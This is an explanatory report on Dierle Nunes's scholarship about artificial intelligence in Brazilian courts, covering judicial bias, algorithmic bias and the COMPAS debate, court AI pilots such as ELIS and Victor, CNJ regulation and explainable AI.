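# Dierle Nunes on artificial intelligence in Brazilian courts and its regulation

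## Nunes's theory of court procedure and the biases of human judges, 2008–2018

Dierle Nunes is a Brazilian professor of civil procedure, the law governing how courts handle non-criminal disputes. Much of Nunes's recent work, most of it in Portuguese and often with co-authors, examines how artificial intelligence in the courts affects the rights of the people in a case and what limits the law should place on it. This work and Nunes's doubts about machines grew out of two earlier arguments, both of which start from the human judge who decides alone. In 2008 Nunes published a theory of what makes a court decision legitimate, and in 2018 a book, with two colleagues, on the systematic errors of human judgement in lawsuits.

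Nunes earned a doctorate at the Pontifical Catholic University of Minas Gerais (PUC Minas) and has taught there and at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG). In *A technological shift in procedural law (from automation to transformation)*, Nunes (2020) lists the PUC Minas post and credits a research group linked to both universities, "Democratic Constitutional Proceduralism and procedural reforms". As its name suggests, the group's programme is that the constitution's guarantees should shape every step of a lawsuit. In *Plano de Ensino*, Nunes (2025) outlines a sixty-hour UFMG course on the "technological turn" in law, Nunes's term for the stage at which technology changes the basic ideas of procedure as well as its speed.

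### Brazil's courts and their caseload

The National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees every Brazilian court except the Supreme Federal Court. It collects the courts' statistics and sets rules for their administration, including their use of AI. Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026) reports that, by the CNJ's count, pending cases fell from 84.4 million in 2023 to 79.1 million in 2024 and 75.0 million at the start of 2026. The CNJ's *Sumário Executivo Justiça em Números 2025* (2025) gives a slightly higher total for December 2024, 80.6 million, of which 62.2 million were in the state courts. Edson Fachin, who presides over both the Supreme Court and the CNJ, described the current figure as roughly one lawsuit for every two voters and used it to argue for more AI in the courts.

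The number of new court cases in Brazil has grown faster than the number of judges. According to Campos (2026), in *Data Venia*, a newspaper column on the courts, Brazilian courts received about 40.7 million new cases in 2025, up from 25.3 million in 2009. Over the same period, the number of judges rose from 13,683 to 16,108. New cases per judge therefore rose from about 1,850 a year to about 2,530, or more than ten every working day.

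Many of these cases resemble one another. The state is one of the main litigants, especially in tax collection and in pension and welfare claims, so thousands of cases may depend on a single legal question. Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure (the CPC 2015), which became law in 2015 and took effect in 2016, has a procedure for such cases. A higher court selects representative cases, suspends the rest, and decides the common question once. The lower courts then apply the answer to every suspended case. Someone still has to read each new filing and work out which precedent, if any, applies. Software can sort similar texts into known categories cheaply, which is a large part of why automation appeals to Brazilian courts.

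Nunes was open to special treatment for mass litigation. Nunes recalls in the 2020 article that a 2010 paper had proposed different procedures for different types of litigation, and that the CPC 2015 adopted the idea "to some extent". But Nunes and Bahia (2010), in *Processo, jurisdição e processualismo constitucional democrático na América Latina*, complained that Brazilian courts, to improve the count of cases "resolved", were fixing uniform positions before anyone had argued the cases properly. They singled out the CNJ's productivity targets and the running tally of court output on its website.

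### The 2008 theory

The book behind that complaint, Nunes's *Processo Jurisdicional Democrático* ("democratic judicial procedure", 2008), gives a history of procedure before presenting a theory. It begins with procedure before liberalism, from the thirteenth century to the eighteenth, and moves on to the liberal procedure that followed the French Revolution, in which the law treated the parties as formally equal and left them to run the case. It then turns to the reformers who enlarged the judge's role. Anton Menger and Franz Klein did so through legislation and Oskar Bülow through legal theory, and the movement peaked with the Florence access-to-justice project of the 1970s. Brazil's reforms since the 1990s come next, under the heading of "procedural neoliberalism" or "pseudo-socialisation". Nunes's examples include the summary dismissal of repetitive suits and an official campaign for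 conciliation. Finally, Nunes attacks what the book calls the dogma of the judge's leading role and proposes an alternative.

Nunes and Bahia set out this criticism in their article two years later. They argue that it is unrealistic to assume every judge has the legal, economic, philosophical and sociological training to apply the law well without help from the parties. Judges also work with poor infrastructure and under pressure to produce decisions on an industrial scale. Nor, they argue, can a judge voice the values of society, because a country as plural as Brazil has no uniform set of values. A judge who relies on private conviction in these conditions may be wrong, or may impose a personal view in the name of law. Nunes and Bahia call this "judicial solipsism".

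Nunes argues that a decision's legitimacy comes from how it is made, not from the judge's personal virtues. The idea goes back to the Italian jurist Elio Fazzalari and to Aroldo Plínio Gonçalves, who developed it in Minas Gerais. In this theory, a court process is a structure in which the people a decision will affect take part, on equal terms, in preparing it. Nunes adds the terms "comparticipation", meaning that judge, parties and lawyers share responsibility for the result, and "polycentrism", meaning that none of them is the centre of the case. The judge still decides, but only on material that the others have had a real chance to shape.

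Nunes's theory therefore demands more of the *contraditório*, which in Brazilian law traditionally meant that each side hears the other's case and may respond. He keeps that formal minimum and adds a substantive right to influence the decision, along with a right not to be surprised by it. A party whose brief nobody weighs has been heard only formally, without influencing the decision. The right to influence is therefore closely tied to the judge's duty to give reasons (*fundamentação*), since a losing party can check the written reasons to see whether an argument had any effect.

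To the objection that courts with tens of millions of cases have no time for so much debate, Nunes and Bahia answer with a distinction they take from the Italian proceduralist Michele Taruffo, between efficiency as speed and low cost and efficiency as the quality of decisions. They also claim that debate saves time. When the first judge skips it, errors multiply and the parties appeal with good prospects; when the first judge takes it seriously, appeals become rarer or fail more often. This is plausible, but they offer little evidence for it. They point to experience abroad, and on Brazil they concede that reliable figures do not exist and cite scattered data showing reversal rates above 20 per cent. Those rates show that first decisions are often overturned, but not that more debate would have prevented the reversals.

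The theory also contains a tension, which Nunes and his co-authors admit. They want courts to protect minorities when legislatures will not, which requires judges willing to act against majorities. Their main example is the recognition of same-sex couples, on which Congress had stalled for years. Yet they reject judicial activism based on the judge's own values, and they treat the courts as a last resort for political demands. They respond by requiring judges to base their decisions on constitutional rights and on arguments made in open debate, which limits the influence of personal preference but does not remove it.

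### The same duties in the 2015 code

Three provisions of the CPC 2015 put much of this into statute. Article 10 bars judges at every level from basing a decision on a ground the parties have had no chance to discuss, even if the judge is entitled to raise it unprompted. For example, a judge who suspects that a contract clause is void must put the point to the parties before ruling, even if neither side has mentioned it. The 2008 book has a subsection on this kind of surprise ruling.

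Under Article 489, paragraph 1, item IV, a decision does not count as reasoned if it fails to address every argument capable, in theory, of undermining its conclusion. Nunes and Bahia quote nearly the same words from Article 476 of the draft code, alongside items on decisions that merely paraphrase a statute or give reasons that would fit any outcome. They add that Nunes and Humberto Theodoro Júnior had defended this conception in an earlier article. Brazil's constitution makes an unreasoned decision void. But the words "capable of undermining" leave the judge to decide which arguments qualify. In 2016 the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for questions of federal statute, read the clause that way, holding that a judge who has found sufficient grounds need not answer every point the parties raise. Much of the parties' right to influence the decision therefore depends on how honestly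 judges decide which arguments they must answer.

Article 926 requires courts, as institutions, to make their case law uniform and keep it stable, coherent and *íntegra*, a word that suggests decisions united by common principles. Homci (2022), in *O tribunal deve manter a sua jurisprudência íntegra, e agora?*, treats that integrity as a guarantee of access to justice. In Nunes's theory, the duty matters most in mass litigation, where a precedent binds thousands of people who never argued the leading case. Its legitimacy therefore depends on how fully the court heard the arguments in that case and on whether later litigants can show that their own cases differ.

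### Distrusting impartiality: the 2018 book

In his 2008 theory, Nunes distrusts the solitary judge mainly on political and philosophical grounds. In 2018 he, Natanael Lud and Flávio Pedron added psychological grounds in *Desconfiando da imparcialidade dos sujeitos processuais*, a book about the partiality of everyone who takes part in a case, lawyers and parties as well as judges. It starts from the premise, in a passage that later Brazilian scholars quote, that behavioural research has badly weakened the belief that people decide fully rationally. People rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that ignore some relevant information, and these produce cognitive biases, errors that lean in a predictable direction. Nunes later placed the book within a "cognitive turn" that began in the 1970s and reached lawyers only recently.

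Writers who build on the book have applied it to appeal panels, where a judge may go along with colleagues to avoid dissent, or start from the first figure a colleague proposes. The second tendency is anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate, and it is probably the easiest bias to demonstrate in lawyers. In the best-known experiment, which Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack published in 2006, German legal professionals read the file of a shoplifting case and then rolled a pair of dice loaded to total either three or nine. Participants who rolled nine proposed sentences averaging about eight months, and those who rolled three proposed about five, although the roll was obviously irrelevant to the case.

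The result is striking, but the experiment had few participants and used a fictional case. Nobody argued against the number, and no appeal court would read the reasons. These omissions matter a great deal for Nunes's theory, because opposing argument and appeal are supposed to keep a judge in check.

An invented case shows how they might work. A bank wrongly puts a customer on a credit blacklist, and the customer sues for R$100,000 in moral damages. The CPC 2015 requires claimants to name the sum they seek, so every such file contains an anchor. Suppose that a judge who had seen no figure would award R$10,000, and that the demand raises the award to R$30,000. The bank then shows that the listing lasted eleven days and that no lender refused the customer credit in that time. It also cites five comparable rulings from the same court, with awards between R$5,000 and R$12,000. The judge now has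 other numbers to start from and reasons to doubt the customer's figure. To award R$30,000, the judge must also explain in writing, under Article 489, why this case deserves more than double the highest of those awards. If the judge can't think of an explanation, the award may well fall, and if it stays at R$30,000, the bank has something specific to challenge on appeal.

The right to reply does not automatically correct anchoring. A bank that offered R$500 would be introducing an anchor of its own. The parties can also respond only to influences they can see. If the judge's starting point is a large award from an unrelated trial that morning, neither side will know to answer it.

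The standard objection to debiasing judges is that knowing about a bias seldom removes it. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that people warned about anchoring still drifted towards the anchor. On this view, lectures on psychology for judges would achieve little and might even do harm by giving them unearned confidence. Lopes argues in *Debiasing Strategies and Judicial Decision-Making* that the law's existing tools catch explicit partiality, such as a judge's family tie to a party, but miss biases that subtly affect how a judge perceives a case. Lopes therefore explores a duty to improve judges' own capabilities.

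The subtitle of the 2018 book names both the mitigation of biases' effects and "debiasing", the attempt to reduce the biases themselves. Nunes's procedural theory offers the first. It relies on an opponent who gains by finding the judge's errors, and obliges the judge to respond, rather than expecting judges to notice their own errors, which the warned participants failed to do. A 2000 study by Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer gives this approach some support. Car experts valued a used car after hearing a suggested price, and the price influenced their estimates much less when they first had to list reasons why it might be wrong. An opposing brief does something similar for a judge, provided the judge reads it before settling on a figure. A judge who reads it afterwards can still write a tidy rebuttal, and this is hard to detect under Article 489.

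A judge with more than ten new cases a day does not have time to read carefully, so some Brazilian scholars have looked to software for help with judges' biases. Fritz (2021), in the master's dissertation *É necessário utilizar a inteligência artificial para mitigar heurísticas e vieses cognitivos*, concludes that AI is necessary to reduce discriminatory decisions in Brazilian courts, provided that its makers and users hold it to criteria of procedural fairness. Nunes sat on the dissertation's examining board, but that does not mean he shares its conclusion. In 2018, the same year as the book on human bias, Nunes and Ana Luiza Marques published an article on the biases of algorithms and the risks of letting machines decide.

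## The case against machine judges and the technological turn, 2018–2020

Nunes and Marques's article on algorithmic bias and machine judges appeared in November 2018 in *Revista de Processo*, a Brazilian law journal. Algorithmic bias is systematic disadvantage that a computer system's outputs impose on some people, often because of patterns in the underlying data. This report takes the first steps of the article's argument from quotations in *Inteligência artificial e decisão judicial* (Sales, Coutinho and Paraiso, 2021). *Inteligência artificial e decisão judicial* cites the quoted text only as "Nunes (2018)", but it is almost certainly this article.

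In those passages Nunes begins with the model, a simplified picture of some part of the world that a program uses to make predictions. Its makers choose what information to include according to their own aims and priorities, and whatever they leave out becomes a blind spot. Some blind spots are harmless. Google Maps, for example, ignores buildings because a driver needs only the roads. A more serious one arose when schools in Washington rated teachers largely on their pupils' test scores, ignoring how well a teacher ran a classroom or helped pupils with trouble at home. Administrators could quickly pick out apparently weak teachers, but they risked misjudging some of them. Ávila and Corazza (2022) use the same two examples in *Os vieses algorítmicos na função decisória dos sistemas de inteligência artificial* and trace them to Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

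Nunes then argues that because people are biased, an algorithm they build will probably be biased too, through the data they supply and without anyone intending it. If a court had for years awarded smaller sums to claimants from poor districts, for example, software trained on its rulings would reproduce the lower awards, and a user might mistake the result for a neutral calculation.

The danger is greater because not everyone can see how the system reached its output. On this opacity, the 2020 article cites Nunes's work with Marques and a paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell. Burrell distinguishes opacity caused by company secrecy, which disclosure could cure, from the opacity of models too complex for their own engineers to follow. Ávila and Corazza explain how either kind affects procedure. A judge has to give reasons, which a party can challenge even if they are biased or wrong, but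 a score with no visible method gives the party nothing to challenge. In Nunes's terms, the party has lost the right to influence the decision. Nunes therefore rejects machine judges. *Virada tecnológica no direito processual e etapas do emprego da tecnologia* (Nunes, 2022) restates this conclusion, citing Marques: courts make "sensitive decisions", and technology should mainly assist with them.

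Nunes and Aurélio Viana made a similar distinction in another 2018 article, which Sales and colleagues also quote. They welcome software that gathers and sorts material surprisingly fast. They also see why courts might want more from it, since any technique that promises to reduce a backlog they put at about 100 million cases will be attractive, and a machine's apparent neutrality appeals to people who value equal treatment and legal certainty. But they reject the belief that such tools always do better work than people, and they call for rules on the transparency of both procedures and results. Viana later questioned the human side of this comparison, arguing in *O juiz-robô e o crepúsculo da atividade decisória humana* (2021) that judges have already outsourced much of their deciding to advisers and interns as well as algorithms.

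### COMPAS and two measures of fairness

Sales and colleagues call COMPAS the most emblematic legal case of algorithmic bias. This American program, made by Northpointe, uses a questionnaire to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending on a scale of one to ten. Judges in some states consult the score when they decide on release or sentence.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Ávila and Corazza report that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk, against 28 per cent of black defendants, so both kinds of error favoured white defendants.

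Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, and the rates were similar for both races. Of the defendants rated higher risk, 63 per cent of the black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. The company said the error rates differed because the groups reoffended at different rates overall, 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

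Both sides had their arithmetic right. An invented example shows how a tool can pass one test and fail the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that prove right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | 40% (200 of 500) | 13% (100 of 750) |

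A high rating means the same thing in both groups, and the tool catches 60 per cent of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is three times as likely to get a high rating in group A. The reason is a simple identity. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high ratings that prove right, and *t* the share of reoffenders the tool catches. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high is then

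*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

If *v* and *t* are equal across groups but *p* is not, the result must differ between the groups. In 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that no tool that makes mistakes can fully satisfy both kinds of fairness when the groups' rates differ.

The proof complicates the 2018 argument, since unequal error rates do not by themselves show that a model has absorbed prejudice. But Nunes's point about data also applies to the rates Northpointe used in its defence. They count new arrests rather than new crimes, so heavier policing of black neighbourhoods would raise them. Someone also has to decide whether it is worse to jail people who would not have reoffended or to release people who will. That is a legal choice, and with COMPAS no defendant had a chance to argue about it.

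Eric Loomis was sentenced in Wisconsin to six years in prison and five under supervision after a high COMPAS score. Sales and colleagues recount that he appealed on the ground that nobody could contest a secret formula. The state's Supreme Court rejected the appeal in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that a judge could consult the score so long as it did not determine the sentence. The court also required that the score come with a written warning about the tool's limits in future cases. This only partly answers his complaint because, as Ávila and Corazza object, a defendant who knows the questions still cannot tell how each answer affected the result. Loomis could have corrected a wrong arrest date, for example, but could not have argued that the formula gave the date too much weight.

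### Biased people and biased code

For Nunes, algorithmic bias continues the problem of the 2018 book on judges' biases, because people with predictable errors of judgement build the software. One reply is that code is easier to correct than people, as Mullainathan argued in *The New York Times* in 2019 by comparing two studies he had worked on. In one, researchers sent invented job applications to employers and found that applicants with typically white names got about 50 per cent more calls. The study took months, and nobody could directly change how the employers thought afterwards. In the other, researchers examined software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software treated past spending as a sign of illness, so it understated the needs of black patients, on whom less money had been spent. When the researchers changed what the software predicted, the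 measured bias fell by 84 per cent.

The comparison is a good one, but the hospital researchers had the data and a cooperative manufacturer, while Loomis had neither. Mullainathan's reply therefore works best as an argument for open systems and outside audits, which Nunes also wants. Ávila and Corazza offer New Jersey as a model. The state adopted a risk tool whose workings appeared in a published report, so outsiders could confirm that it did not use race or sex. The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 16 per cent, though this can't all be attributed to the tool because New Jersey was overhauling its bail system at the same time.

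A flaw in software that a whole state uses affects every case, while a judge's prejudice affects only the cases in one courtroom. But a single correction also removes the software flaw everywhere.

The parallel also creates a difficulty for Nunes. If judges misunderstand their own motives, as the 2018 book contends, their written reasons may be sincere and still omit what actually moved them, so human judges are opaque too. Nunes's position is therefore easier to defend as a claim about procedure than as one about psychology. Even if a judgment omits its real cause, an appeal court can strike it down for failing to address an argument, and a named person is accountable for it, whereas neither remedy is available for an unexplained score. This supports a ban on unexplained decisions, but banning a machine that gave reasons open to challenge would require a separate argument.

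Others give more weight to the benefits. Buckland, in *AI, Judges and Judgement*, notes that the Crown Courts of England and Wales ended 2022 with more than 60,000 outstanding cases, and argues that AI could deliver standardised outcomes faster and at lower cost. Winter, in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, accepts that AI seems to promise greater fairness and wider access to justice, but finds that problems with discrimination and transparency have already put democratic principles under pressure, most visibly in bail decisions.

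### From automation to transformation

Nunes accepted the use of computers in courts. The 2020 article warns lawyers against "irrational rejectionism", because if they refuse to study the new tools, the market alone will design them. In it, Nunes borrows a distinction between automation and transformation from Richard Susskind, a British writer on the future of legal services. Automation puts new technology into old working practices. For example, an electronic case file that moves to the next stage without a clerk saves time, but the stages stay the same and the file needs no AI. Transformation changes the stages, or the legal concepts behind them. Nunes uses "technological turn" (*virada tecnológica*) mainly for transformation.

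Mass litigation is the best example. When a Brazilian court picks a leading case to settle thousands of similar ones, it usually does not know how many lawsuits its ruling will affect. Software that compares the texts of filings could count them. Nunes suggests that, besides helping courts manage cases, the count could help a party whom the ruling will bind to ask for a leading case with fuller arguments. The same data could show whether a court follows its own precedents, as Article 926 of the CPC 2015 requires. Both uses would help a party influence a decision that judges still make.

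The idea of a technological turn caught on, and the 2022 edition of *Inteligência Artificial e Direito Processual*, the collection on the subject edited by Nunes, Lucon and Wolkart (2022), runs to 960 pages. In the 2022 article Nunes adds an earlier stage to the scheme, virtualisation, in which paper files become digital ones, and finds that even this stage changes the law. For example, lawyers long thought it nearly impossible to prove that something had not happened, but a computer's activity log can now provide that proof.

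In *O potencial da inteligência artificial para a otimização do sistema de dimensionamento de conflitos*, Andrade and Nunes (2023) give the technological turn a political aim, a digital justice centred on the human being, which they ground in Nunes's theory of democratic procedure. They argue that the usual remedies for slow courts, such as more money, fewer appeals and more binding precedents, work from the top down and do not account for how many cases come from the same habitual litigants, who keep breaking the same rules. They propose to work "bottom up", using data on who sues whom and why to design procedures that ordinary people can follow. The article shows what the data might reveal, including how often parties appeal and how much similar decisions vary, but it reports no trial of a procedure designed this way.

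### Settling disputes online

Online dispute resolution (ODR), in which parties settle a dispute on a digital platform, is the 2020 article's main example of transformation. It began in the mid-1990s with disputes between online buyers and sellers who would never meet. Two early writers on ODR called technology a "fourth party" because software can do part of a mediator's work. eBay's system, which handled some 60 million disputes a year, has the usual design. The parties first report what went wrong, and the program then identifies where they agree and suggests a solution. A human mediator steps in only if that fails, followed by an arbitrator if mediation fails too.

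Nunes stresses that whoever builds the platform also sets its goals. eBay's goal was to increase sales. In 2010 it tracked several hundred thousand users for three months before and after a dispute, and found that even those who lost traded more afterward. The only buyers who traded less were those whose cases took more than six weeks. Resolving disputes quickly evidently kept customers, but the study could not show whether the outcomes were fair.

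Nunes's more troubling example comes from Brazil, where companies that face thousands of consumer claims analyse their past cases to estimate what a court would award, then set a chatbot to offer settlements of 30 to 40 per cent of that amount. A customer whose claim would bring R$10,000 in court might get an offer of R$3,500. Accepting could be sensible, because a lawsuit takes years and might fail, but the customer can't judge the discount without the R$10,000 figure, which only the company knows. Nunes therefore calls the hope that technology will make occasional litigants the equals of habitual ones "romantic (albeit possible)", and expects the gap in information to widen.

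Nunes's remedy is to bring online dispute resolution (ODR) inside the courts, provided that the process is transparent, the parties know what they are agreeing to, they can leave the online phase in specific cases, and a human facilitator is available live on request. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal comes close to this model. It took claims of up to C$5,000 and led the parties from a free online guide through direct negotiation to a human facilitator. If they still disagreed, an adjudicator gave a written decision with reasons. Most cases took 60 to 90 days. In Brazil, the court handling the reorganisation of the telephone company Oi, which had more than 65,000 creditors, used an online platform to reach over 46,000 agreements. This is evidence that ODR can work on a large scale inside a lawsuit, though not that small creditors got good terms.

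### Two trials in the tax courts

For AI itself, Nunes relies on two experiments in tax enforcement, where a city sues residents over unpaid local taxes. The state court of Pernambuco built ELIS to screen new cases from the city of Recife. Staff chose sample cases to train it to spot errors in the debtor's record, cases in the wrong court and debts past the legal time limit. In a test outside the live system, ELIS sorted 5,247 cases in three days. It passed 4,447 as ready to proceed, marked 640 as past the time limit, and found 160 with a faulty debt certificate, 16 in the wrong court and 14 with conflicting data.

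These figures come from the court's own systems director. The five categories add up to 5,277, thirty more than the reported total of 5,247. The first three alone add up to that total, so the last two may overlap with them. A more serious problem is that the account describes the sorting as accurate but gives no error rate and does not identify who checked it.

The Rio de Janeiro pilot went further: its software acted on people's property. For each debtor who had neither paid nor offered security, it looked up the current debt and froze money through the system that links courts to banks. If the frozen money covered the debt, the software moved the sum to a court account, released any surplus and drafted the decision. If not, it blocked the debtor's vehicles, searched tax records for other assets and drafted a different decision. Judges reviewed the result of every step.

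According to Fábio Ribeiro Porto, a judge of the Rio court whose account Nunes quotes at length, the program handled 6,619 cases in just over three days. It recovered the full debt in 1,532 cases and part of it in 1,157, and found nothing in 3,930. The city collected R$31.9 million. Porto says the program took an average of 25 seconds per case, against 35 minutes for a person, and calls it 1,400 per cent faster. But 35 minutes is 84 times 25 seconds, so by his figures it was about 8,300 per cent faster. The 25 seconds also seem to leave out the judges' review, which would overstate the program's advantage.

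Porto counts three errors, or 0.05 per cent, against an average human error rate of 15 per cent, for which the quoted passage gives no source. The passage also omits how many debtors later challenged a seizure, which matters because a program can follow its instructions correctly and still freeze someone's salary, which is usually exempt. Under the CPC 2015, a judge can freeze a bank balance without warning, and the debtor then has five days to show that the money is exempt.

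Nunes presents both trials as promising and does not question the numbers. Whether the trials are consistent with the case against machine judges depends on what counts as deciding. According to the court, ELIS could insert draft documents and even sign orders "if so allowed by the judge". José Faustino Macêdo, a judge in the Recife tax court, told the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* that ELIS does decide in a way, since it determines whether a case is in order. Sales and colleagues, who report the remark, make the same point about Victor, a system that sorts appeals at the Supreme Federal Court.

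The 640 cases marked out of time show the problem. In Brazilian law, a ruling that a claim has expired is a ruling on its merits, and it can depend on more than the dates on the certificate. Suppose a tax debt became final in January 2012 and the city sued in 2018. The limit is five years, so the claim looks late. But if the taxpayer had asked in 2015 to pay by instalments, that request acknowledged the debt and restarted the five-year period. A system that uses only the dates on the certificate would get the case wrong. If it also signed the order, it would have judged the case, whatever the court called it, and the city would have to discover the mistake on its own.

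Andrade and Nunes insisted in 2023 that courts should use AI to support judges and not delegate judging to it. One of their reasons is that existing software cannot yet weigh values or the particulars of a case, but this reason weakens as software improves. The 2018 reason, that a party must be able to see and contest the grounds of a decision, applies however capable the software is, so it provides a better standard for assessing ELIS. A draft meets that standard if it states the dates it relied on and a judge checks it before signing, while a signature authorised in advance meets it only if someone examines the case. The Pernambuco test processed about 1,750 cases a day, and a judge spending one minute on each result would need about 29 hours to review a day's output.

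## Explainable systems and the AI tools in Brazil's courts, 2020–2023

In August 2020 the CNJ issued Resolution 332, the first national rules for AI in Brazil's courts. A new resolution replaced it in 2025. Under the 2020 rules, a program like ELIS could propose a decision, but the judge had to be free to reject it and able to review the data behind it. Any proposal also had to come with an explanation that a human authority could audit. When choosing a technique for software that helps draft judgments, courts had to give most weight to whether it showed the steps leading to its result. Parties and lawyers had a right to be told in clear language that a service used AI, but the resolution did not expressly entitle a losing party to see the program's explanation.

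Courts also had to check each model for prejudice before using it. If a court found discriminatory bias, it had to correct it or, if it couldn't, withdraw the model. The CNJ discouraged the use of AI in criminal cases, especially for predictive decisions, a position that would have covered tools like COMPAS.

Andrade and Nunes call the resolution a pioneering landmark, though they also see it as an example of a Brazilian habit of regulating new matters without going through Congress. They add that enforcement of its ethical rules was still very limited in 2023, relying on a study in which Nunes was one of the researchers.

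Article 20 of the data protection law, which Congress passed in 2018, offers a narrower protection. It lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, such as a refusal of credit. On request, the organisation must also give clear information about its criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets. If it withholds information on those grounds, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The original text required a human to carry out the review, but a 2019 amendment removed that requirement, so another program can in principle do it. The word "solely" matters more for the courts, because once a judge has signed a computer-generated draft, even after only glancing at it, the decision is arguably no longer automated and Article 20 no longer applies. According to Guimaraes, the authority later held a public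 consultation on AI and the review of automated decisions.

### How many tools, and for what

The Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a private university and research institute, produced the study on enforcement. In *Inteligência Artificial*, Salomão, Tauk and colleagues (2023) report that the first round found 47 courts using AI for some task in 2020 and the second found 64 tools in 2021. For the third round, the researchers visited five courts and the CNJ. They kept the courts' wording in the answers, so the descriptions are largely the courts' accounts of themselves.

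Andrade and Nunes cite the CNJ's count of 111 projects in 53 courts in 2022, up 171 per cent on the year before. That implies about 41 projects in 2021, well below the FGV's 64 tools. The CNJ counted projects on its own platform, so part of the increase may reflect courts registering work they were already doing. The CNJ's *Pesquisa Uso de Inteligência Artificial (IA) no Poder Judiciário* (2024) reports 140 projects in 62 courts in 2023, based on a 51-question form that 91 courts and three councils answered that November.

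That platform, Sinapses, began at the state court of Rondônia, in the Amazon. From 2017 the court's staff trained a model on 44,000 orders and judgments. By 2018 it could identify a case's current stage and predict the next step, search for case law using the text of the first petition, and suggest words as a judge typed. The court and the CNJ then agreed to expand the system nationwide, and Resolution 332 made it the place where courts store, train, share and audit their models. Andrade and Nunes cite research that credits Sinapses with easing two old problems: projects lapsing when a court's management changed, and courts unknowingly building the same tool. Each court is still responsible for its own models and data, so a model's presence on the platform does not show that anyone outside the court has checked it.

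Salomão and colleagues list 38 models on Sinapses in September 2022. Of these, 28 were in production, including ELIS, and 21 came from Rondônia. Judging by their names, most sort text, for example by type of case or by subject. A few come closer to a judge's work. One deals with requests for urgent relief, another with free legal aid, and a third generates text for judges.

Victor, which the Supreme Federal Court developed with the University of Brasília, turns scanned pages into text, separates the documents in a file, labels the main ones, and matches appeals to the constitutional questions that come up most often. Dias Toffoli, then the court's president, said that it did in five seconds what took an employee between 40 minutes and an hour. The appeals must raise an issue of "general repercussion", one that matters beyond the parties. The constitution lets the court refuse an appeal for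 lack of general repercussion only if two-thirds of the justices agree, so Victor cannot lawfully make that judgement. But when the court has already ruled on a question, matching an appeal to it can decide the appeal's outcome. Andrade and Nunes give no error rate for the matching, though they report about 90 per cent precision for a related system, RAFA 2030, which only labels cases by the United Nations' development goals.

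PEDRO bears most directly on Nunes's concerns. Brazil has more than 2,000 precedents that lower courts must follow, too many for a judge to remember. Researchers at the University of Brasília built PEDRO with support from the CNJ and the United Nations Development Programme. A judge can paste in a long legal text and get a list of precedents, each with a similarity percentage. The version delivered in 2023 covered more than 300 questions. Courts then had 1.7 million cases on hold, over a million of them because of those questions.

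Andrade and Nunes report that PEDRO was more than 80 per cent accurate, and that legal researchers who checked its suggestions by hand found them correct for every initial petition. The two tests presumably measured different things, but the article doesn't define either measure or give a sample size. The second result comes from an internal document by a professor at the university that built the tool. The difference between the results matters at this scale because even a 10 per cent error rate would mean 100,000 wrong suggestions in a million cases.

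Andrade and Nunes conclude from these projects that AI can significantly shorten lawsuits. But their figures are for seconds per task, and a faster task shortens a lawsuit only if the case was waiting for it. Their other claims are more modest and easier to accept. They say software can find analogies and contradictions that people reading files one at a time would miss, and can take over repetitive work. The risks they list are bias, opacity, threats to privacy, job losses, and doubt about who is liable when a machine causes harm. They also include risks unrelated to courts, such as robotic weapons and an "intelligence explosion" that people could not control.

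Andrade and Nunes want courts to use AI very carefully, even in the supporting role they allow it. Doneda and co-authors argue that human intervention in some decisions is an ethical requirement in itself, regardless of what machines can do or any gain in efficiency.

### Why deep networks are opaque

Andrade and Nunes also summarise Nunes's earlier account of the phases of AI. In the first phase, symbolic AI, experts write precise rules for the machine to follow. People can trace an error to the rule that caused it, but complicated situations need too many rules. In the second, machine learning, a system finds patterns in data and applies them to new cases without anyone writing the rules. Nunes placed a further phase in the future, with general AI that is not confined to one field and then superintelligent AI. The second phase made explanation a problem, because a learned pattern need not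 correspond to any rule a person would recognise.

The problem is worst in deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, combines the results and passes a number to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the outputs fit the examples. No single weight stands for a legal idea such as "out of time". An engineer with the full code could follow every multiplication and still not know why the network linked one appeal to a precedent and left out another.

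In *The Use of Explainable Artificial Intelligence as a Tool*, Nunes and Andrade (2023) review research on explainable AI (XAI), a family of methods that show which inputs or rules led a model to its output. They conclude that any transparent system must have explainability built in, to counter opacity and turn "black boxes" into "glass boxes". They want public policy to encourage systems that people can interpret, and expect this to make automated decisions more legitimate. In Nunes's theory of procedure, though, legitimacy depends on the parties' chance to influence the result, so an explanation that only the court's engineers see might improve the software without helping the parties.

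Andrade had described the methods in more detail with another UFMG colleague in *Da “Caixa-Preta” à “Caixa de Vidro”* (Alves and Andrade, 2021). They distinguish models that people can understand directly from opaque ones that need a separate explanation afterwards. They suggest that most models trained on labelled examples are easy to explain, and that the opaque ones are mainly those that learn without labels. This is misleading, because many opaque deep networks also learn from labelled examples. A model's opacity comes from its size and structure, however it was trained.

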